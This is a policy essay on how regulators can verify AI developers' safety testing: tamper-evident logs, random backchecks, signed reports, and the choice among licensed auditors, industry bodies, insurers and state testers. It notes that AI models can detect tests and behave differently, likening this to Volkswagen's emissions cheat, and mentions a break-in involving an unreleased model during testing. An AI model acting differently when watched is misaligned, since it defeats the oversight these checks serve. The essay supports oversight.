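A chain of hashes can protect the whole record of testing, much as the single hash described earlier can prove that a company has not altered a test plan. Each time the developer runs an evaluation, its computers automatically write an entry with the model version, the settings, the time, the result and a hash of the previous entry. If someone later edits or deletes an entry, the hash stored in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will detect the change.

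A company could still rebuild the entire chain with new hashes, so it sends the latest hash to the regulator every evening. The hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the tests. If the regulator later inspects the log, it can use the hash to tell whether the company has changed any earlier entries since that evening.

With such a log, a regulator could see if a developer had rerun failed tests until the model passed. The developer could truthfully state in its final report that the model had passed, but the log would also show the failures.

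The log cannot show a test run on another computer, nor prove that an entry was true when the computer wrote it. Records of computing use offer a partial check. If a company's evaluation team used 200,000 hours of processing in a month and the log accounts for only 150,000, the regulator can ask what the other 50,000 were for. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as failed jobs or preparation, and a small test would be easy to hide in a total that large.

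### Reports that a small office can compare

Regulators also waste time when every developer reports in its own way. A standard form could include the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts, the hours and computing power spent on elicitation, the best and average results, the threshold, and any planned tests the developer did not run, with the reasons. Illinois will require developers to publish some of their summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims easier to verify. With standard reports, a regulator could see, for example, that a company had spent 300 hours eliciting its last model's biological abilities but only 40 on the new one's.

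Companies that fill in a fixed reporting form have an incentive to do well at whatever it measures. A developer could spend 300 unproductive hours on testing just to match last year's figure. The form is therefore most useful for helping a regulator decide which questions to ask.

Someone at the company should also sign its safety results. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company have had to certify its financial reports, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison. The Illinois law requires the lead auditor to sign the audit, but it doesn't require an executive to sign the developer's own safety claims. A named officer could certify that the published results are accurate and that the company has not left out any result that would change the conclusion.

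Requiring a signature helps mainly because an officer who is personally responsible will ask more questions before signing. But executives may also protect themselves by avoiding bad news. At Boeing, worrying results stayed with the people who found them, and requiring the chief executive to sign a certificate would not have changed what the chief executive knew. The head of evaluations should therefore sign as well, and should be able to attach objections for the regulator that the company cannot edit.

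### How many results should a regulator repeat?

Records and signatures show that a developer reported what its computers recorded, but someone has to repeat a test to find out whether the result is right. Regulators cannot repeat every test, but they can repeat a sample of them, a method called backchecking that helped in Gujarat.

Suppose that a share p of a developer's reported results are materially wrong, and that a regulator chooses n of them at random to repeat. Each choice has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a sound result. The chance of finding at least one wrong result is therefore

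1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 10% of the results are wrong and the regulator repeats 22, the chance is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%.

| Share of results that are wrong | Repeats for a 50% chance of finding one | Repeats for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |

The formula assumes many results to choose from. If a developer reported only 50 and five were wrong, repeating 22 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong result.

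Suppose just one of the 50 results is wrong and the regulator repeats five. The chance that those five include the wrong one is 10%. To raise that chance to 90%, the regulator would have to repeat 45. The wrong result may well be the one that matters most, because a developer under pressure has little reason to skew a result that does not affect the launch.

Random backchecks therefore catch habitual misreporting well but can easily miss a single important error. A regulator should always repeat the few tests that determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold, and choose at random from the rest. The developer must not know the random picks until it has committed to its results.

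The calculation also assumes that a repeat always exposes a wrong result. If it does so only half the time, the regulator needs 45 repeats rather than 22 to have a 90% chance of catching a developer that gets 10% of its results wrong. Honest results also vary from run to run. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's test of research skill. If each bug were an independent trial with the same chance of success, a repeat would usually score between 27 and 37, so a second score of 28 would not show that OpenAI had misreported the first. The regulator should decide before the repeat how large a gap would justify an investigation, and run the test several times if a smaller gap would matter.

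OpenAI would first have to share the bugs or let the regulator run the test on its premises. Some work, such as Astra's 41-hour attack on a browser, is too expensive to repeat. Inspectors could instead read a random sample of the transcripts and rerun only the step the conclusion depended on.

Repeating a developer's tests will not reveal which tests it left out. OpenAI's report on o3-mini, for example, gave no result for the model after extra training on a biological task. A regulator could have reproduced every result in the report and still missed this gap. Someone has to compare the developer's tests with an independently written list of dangers. The regulator could keep such a list, update it after each incident, and require the developer to explain every gap.

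### Volkswagen and the official test

Repeating a test exactly can also confirm a false result. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory emissions tests. The tests followed a published routine, with the car on rollers, and any laboratory that repeated them would have got the same clean reading.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had made for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. They had put portable equipment in three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the official test in a California laboratory.

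Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. When California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test and changed how the pollution controls worked. According to the EPA's notice of September 2015, the software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them afterwards. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

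The researchers caught Volkswagen by changing the test conditions: they measured emissions on the road instead of in the lab, which did not require access to the software. The EU later added road tests to its official procedure. Volkswagen admitted cheating because regulators could refuse to approve its cars for the next year, a power no American regulator has over AI models.

AI models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A regulator should therefore run the most important tests twice, once exactly as the developer ran them, to check that the report was accurate, and once with different wording, tools and surroundings. If the first run matches the developer's result and the second does not, the report was accurate, but the result does not describe how the model behaves in general. The regulator should find out why before it accuses anyone, because the score can also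 change if the new version of the test is harder.

### A minimum package for a small regulator

A regulator with few staff could ask each developer for the following before a major release, and again when it begins to use a much more capable model internally:

1. A test plan filed before testing began, with the dangers considered, the thresholds and a written reason for each test left out.
2. The chained log of evaluation runs, with the latest hash sent every evening.
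3. A standard form for each result that affected a decision, including the effort spent on elicitation.
4. Complete transcripts for a sample of runs that the regulator chooses.
5. Secure access to the model for a fixed period, both as customers will use it and without its safeguards.
6. Unredacted copies of outside evaluators' reports and of written objections by staff.
7. A statement signed by a senior executive and by the head of evaluations.

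Invented numbers can give a rough idea of the staff this would take. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the regulator repeats three decisive tests and five random ones for each model. That makes 160 repeats a year. If each takes one person two weeks, the regulator needs about seven full-time evaluators, plus people to read the plans, logs and objections. If 10% of a developer's results are wrong, five random repeats have only a 41% chance of finding at least one error. The 20 random repeats made over four models have an 88% chance. A small office can therefore learn a good deal about developers' honesty by reviewing the same ones for several years.

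The office would have far fewer staff than the hundreds of public employees that Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need, because it would rely on the developer for most of the testing. It could not search widely for dangers the developer had missed. It would also need evaluators who could carry out a virology test one month and a cyberattack the next, or contracts with specialists who could.

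Regulators are more likely to lack legal authority than money, since New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. The European Commission could probably demand most of the package today, at least for models on the market. New York might obtain the plans, logs and forms by writing a rule. California and Illinois would need new legislation to give their regulators access to models and unredacted records. Until then, those regulators will mostly learn what developers or their auditors choose to disclose.

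## Who should do the checking: licensed private firms, an industry body, insurers or the state?

American lawmakers have not settled who should check AI developers' safety tests. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Lawmakers could leave audits to the companies' own promises, or assign them to government-licensed private firms, an industry body, insurers or public employees.

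### A promise to hire an auditor

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September 2026, but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

The main advantage of a voluntary arrangement is speed. Congress can take years to pass a law, but Anthropic announced its agreement with METR about two weeks after signing the accord. There is also little consensus on what an AI audit should measure. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, said lawmakers need to settle this first. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.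 If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, developers might spend years passing tests that no longer revealed anything.

The accord leaves each company to decide which auditor to hire, what the auditor may see, how much of the report to publish and whether to launch the model if the report is bad. Almost any outside review would therefore satisfy the accord.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that in 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. The commitments set no minimum amount of testing, so they provided no standard for settling the dispute the next year over whether OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o.

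A state can sue a company for deceiving the public if the company advertises independent audits it does not have. California already alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. But a vague promise is hard to break, so a company that fears such a lawsuit has a reason to promise less.

### Private firms with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would set a target, such as a limit on the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. It would then license private regulators, each with its own methods, and require every developer to buy supervision from one of them. A regulator whose clients missed the target could lose its licence.

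The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version called private governance. A developer that chose to be certified by an approved private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's idea into template legislation, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Both proposals respond to the problem that governments understand AI models less well than developers do and change their rules slowly. A private firm can match AI companies' pay and replace an outdated test within days. Competition would also give it a reason to find better methods. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" (Fathom, 2026).

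LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects that developers would typically select and pay the firms that certify them, giving those firms a reason to be lenient.

The threat of losing a licence, which supporters can cite in reply, deters false reports only if the government catches enough of them. If a licence is worth $50 million in future profit and a false report would earn a firm $1 million by keeping a client, lying is profitable unless the government catches more than one false report in 50. A licensing system therefore still needs public employees who can judge a safety evaluation, though fewer than if the government did all the testing itself.

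### California approves auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that made California the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers or systems. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify as IVOs, based on their expertise, independence and how they manage conflicts of interest. Developers can choose their own IVO, and the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The text also states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate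 an AI system in California.

The bill originally offered developers much more in return for certification. The March 2025 version would have given them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Another early version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped both provisions. Under the final law, the fact that a company had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

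According to the law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the meaning of this clause is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer could therefore cite an audit that criticised it, although the injured person's lawyers would probably ask to see the criticism. The companies that most need an audit might be the least likely to commission one, because they would expect a bad report.

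AB 1405 is stricter about auditors than SB 813 is about developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject being audited. They must keep records for ten years. If an auditor breaks these rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

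However, a covered audit examines only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted definition does not. As in Illinois, an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its own safety framework without deciding whether the framework is any good.

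Newsom seems to have thought the laws too slow or too weak, because nine days later he issued Executive Order N-9-26. It moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. (For the register of auditors, Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027.) The order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on four stronger measures: placing IVOs inside leading AI companies, having them verify the companies' risk assessments, creating a government-verified "kill switch", and requiring reports when a developer loses control of a model. The reporting requirement would address the gap that may have let OpenAI avoid reporting the Hugging Face break-in.

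The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents the law as California taking the lead because the federal government is "unable or unwilling" to, and describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Even a voluntary system could be useful groundwork, since a state that later requires audits will need qualified auditors, as Illinois will in 2028.

Connecticut is trying something similar on a smaller scale. SB 5, a broad AI law passed in the spring, creates a multi-year pilot programme in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to LawAI, certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed the law although CCIA had asked him to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory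 environment".

The pilot could show whether companies want certification and how often verifiers refuse it. It will be less useful for showing whether certification makes companies safer, because the companies that apply may differ from those that do not. Researchers had the same difficulty studying Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme.

### A federal version: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make private verification compulsory for the largest developers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

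The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of checking. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks if, over the past three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally.

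Several provisions address weaknesses in today's voluntary evaluations. An IVO would have a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to disclose any material limit on what it saw. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not ask for a softer draft first. If it concluded that a favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to say so. The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding.

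The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to determine that an IVO was independent of the AI industry before licensing it. But only a few developers would be large enough to need an IVO. If there were five, an IVO that lost one as a client would lose a fifth of its possible market.

The standard an IVO must apply is also very broad. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Read literally, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of a $900 billion catastrophe, because the expected loss is only $90 billion. The people who bore the risk might get none of the benefits. Two honest verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions because they guessed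 differently about a product nobody has used yet.

An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters could argue that no firm would accept the work without this protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. The protection also means that a careless IVO would risk little more than its licence. The bill gives developers no similar immunity and leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so a favourable report would not in itself protect a developer from being sued.

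| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer use an IVO? | No | No | Yes, if it is very large |
| Who approves IVOs? | Government Operations Agency | Consumer-protection department | Department of Commerce |
| Who selects and pays the IVO? | The developer | Typically the developer | The developer |
| What does an audit do to the developer's liability? | Relevant evidence in court | Helps in court, but is not a full shield | No special protection |

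The response to a bad report would depend on how urgent the danger is. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison.

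For less urgent problems, the developer would have to explain its planned response, and the IVO would give its opinion of the plan. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the recommended changes, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

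The bill is still in committee, and its future is uncertain. It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have put the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, in charge of licensing (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, objected to that ban (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

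The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, said the bill would federalise the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

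Obernolte, the lead Republican sponsor, had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Instead, on 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Politico reported that it would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

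### An industry body under a federal agency

Congress could instead create an AI equivalent of FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for brokers. Every large developer would have to join and pay fees. The body would write testing rules, send its own examiners into the companies and fine those that broke the rules. As at FINRA, people from outside the industry would hold most of the board seats, and a federal agency could change the rules and hear appeals.

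Such a body would have advantages over a licensed verifier. Its examiners would see every leading developer's practices, so they could tell when one company's tests were much weaker than the others'. A member could not escape a strict examiner by hiring another one or withholding fees. Companies might also tell the body about near misses that they would hide from a prosecutor. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, benefits from such candour.

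The closest thing to an industry body that checks AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It supports safety research and helps its members share information, but it cannot inspect or punish them.

An AI industry body would be at greater risk of capture by its members than FINRA is. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can influence it much on their own. An AI body might have six large members, and one of them could supply a third of its budget and many of its experts. Giving outsiders most of the board seats would help only if they understood the technology, and many people who understand it have worked for a member or would like to.

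A strong agency could reduce this danger by inspecting the body and opening its own cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had this power over FINRA's predecessor and still missed serious misconduct for years. The Department of Commerce, the most likely supervisor for an AI body, would start with far less experience than the SEC had. DeMarzo and colleagues' model also implies that the body would do little more than needed to keep the government from taking over.

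Antitrust law is another problem for an industry body, because rules that delay a dangerous product can also keep out a competitor. A body run by today's leading developers might require tests that a start-up could not afford. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas firms without giving those firms a hearing. In 1975, however, the court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. An AI body would therefore be less exposed to antitrust claims if Congress authorised it, a public agency approved its rules and companies had a right to a hearing. But to judge those rules well, the agency would need much of the expertise that the industry body was supposed to supply.

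### Insurers with money at stake

LawAI proposes replacing the verifier that a developer hires with compulsory liability insurance for harm the developer's models might cause. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas a lenient auditor usually keeps its fee. The insurer would set the premium and could lower it for better safeguards, or refuse cover until the developer ran more tests. If the law prohibited launching without insurance, that refusal would stop the release.

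Insurers have done safety checks before. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured because preventing an explosion cost less than paying a claim. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked.

AI insurers have no such record for catastrophes. Suppose one insurer thinks a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is one in 100. For $1 billion of cover, the first expects to pay out $1 million a year and the second $10 million. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly show which was right, and the more optimistic insurer could charge less and win the business. If the claims from a catastrophe then exceeded what that insurer could pay, its owners would lose no more than they had invested.

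A limit on cover also weakens the insurer's reason to inspect. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $20 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and better testing would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would save society an average of $100 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million. An insurer that considered only its own losses would not pay $10 million for that testing, even though it would save society ten times as much. Developers have the same incentive problem, because they too bear only part of the loss.

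Insurers can also refuse a risk they do not understand. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many excluded terrorism from their policies, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses so that businesses could get cover again. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, the government would have to stop every launch, waive the rule or provide the cover itself.

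Nuclear power offers a partial answer. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurance covers about $500 million per site, and the operators' shared contributions raise the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle losses beyond that. AI developers could likewise share losses above their private insurance, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' testing. They would probably have to pay some of this money in advance, because a catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI could leave several of them unable to pay afterwards.

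Compulsory insurance would work best for harms common enough to price, such as costly mistakes by AI agents or break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Insurers could use claims for these harms to learn which companies control their models well. But as with banks' loans, a good record on ordinary losses would not prove that a company could prevent a catastrophe.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test advanced models. Both are public bodies that do not need developers' fees and have no products to sell. Government testers can also use classified information about weapons.

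AISI is the better-established tester. In 2025, it reported more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before release, but only those the companies agree to provide.

CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary arrangements (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years.

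On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month has about 21 working days, just above the minimum that independent evaluators say they often need. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step. Their support makes cooperation more likely, but a company that found the tests inconvenient could still refuse.

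Like METR, a public tester that relies on companies' consent has to keep them willing to invite it back. Politicians may also put pressure on it. A government that wants its companies to lead the world may dislike a finding that delays one of them, or may want to use a test against a company that has criticised it. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and put more emphasis on innovation and national security. Giving a public tester's director a fixed term and requiring the tester to publish its methods would make political interference harder to hide.

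A regulator with legal powers would not need a company's consent. The European Commission can already demand access to models on the market and restrict their sale. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, yet it might not have applied to that incident, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover internal use.

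A levy on developers could fund the staff needed to use such powers, but civil-service pay rules and slow hiring would still make recruitment difficult unless the legislature changed those too. This difficulty is the main practical argument for private verifiers, even among people who would prefer public ones.

### Comparing and combining them

The five arrangements differ most in who chooses the checker and what happens if the checker is wrong. The row for licensed verifiers describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and the row for an industry body describes what Congress would create if it copied FINRA.

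| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Access | Power to stop a release | Accountability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit | The developer | Usually the developer | Set by contract | None | The auditor's reputation |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from a government list | The developer | A legal right to records, staff and systems | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Loss of licence, but few lawsuits |
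| Industry body | The body assigns its own examiners | All members, through fees | A condition of membership | The body, if Congress allows it | The federal agency can overrule it |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses the insurer, which chooses any inspector | The developer, through premiums | A condition of cover | The insurer, by refusing cover | The insurer pays claims up to a limit |
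| Public testing in the UK and US | The government | Taxpayers | The developer's consent | None | Ministers or officials answer to the legislature |

Congress could remove the main conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act and still use private verifiers. The Department of Commerce could assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a pool that all the developers fund, much as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. This would probably need an amendment, because the bill requires the developer to retain the IVO. Under this system, IVOs would compete to impress the department instead of their clients. But a department with poor judgment would reward the wrong methods, and developers could not choose another IVO.

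CAISI could check the verifiers by repeating a sample of their tests. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce a finding, but the developer's usual IVO should not carry it out. In the earlier example, honest reporting would be more profitable than false reporting if the repeat tests caught more than one false report in 50.

Insurers could also hire verifiers, and they would want to know about any danger that could lead to a claim. They would care less about losses above their policy limits, so public testers could concentrate on the largest catastrophes. An industry body could collect reports of near misses and share the lessons with everyone, which requires less power over competitors than deciding whether a rival may launch.

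Some of these approaches would conflict if combined. Immunity for certified developers, as in the first version of SB 813, would remove most of the claims that liability insurance is supposed to cover, so insurers would have little reason to inspect. A federal law that overrides stronger state laws could end the audits in Illinois before the first one takes place. Trahan's outline would avoid this by letting states require more than the federal minimum. A developer might then face several audits of the same work, which is CCIA's main complaint, although regulators could reduce the cost by accepting one another's reports.

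If an IVO, an insurer and a state regulator shared reports and all relied on the same test transcripts from the developer, one omission could mislead all three. At least one of them would need to run its own tests or take records directly from the developer's computers.
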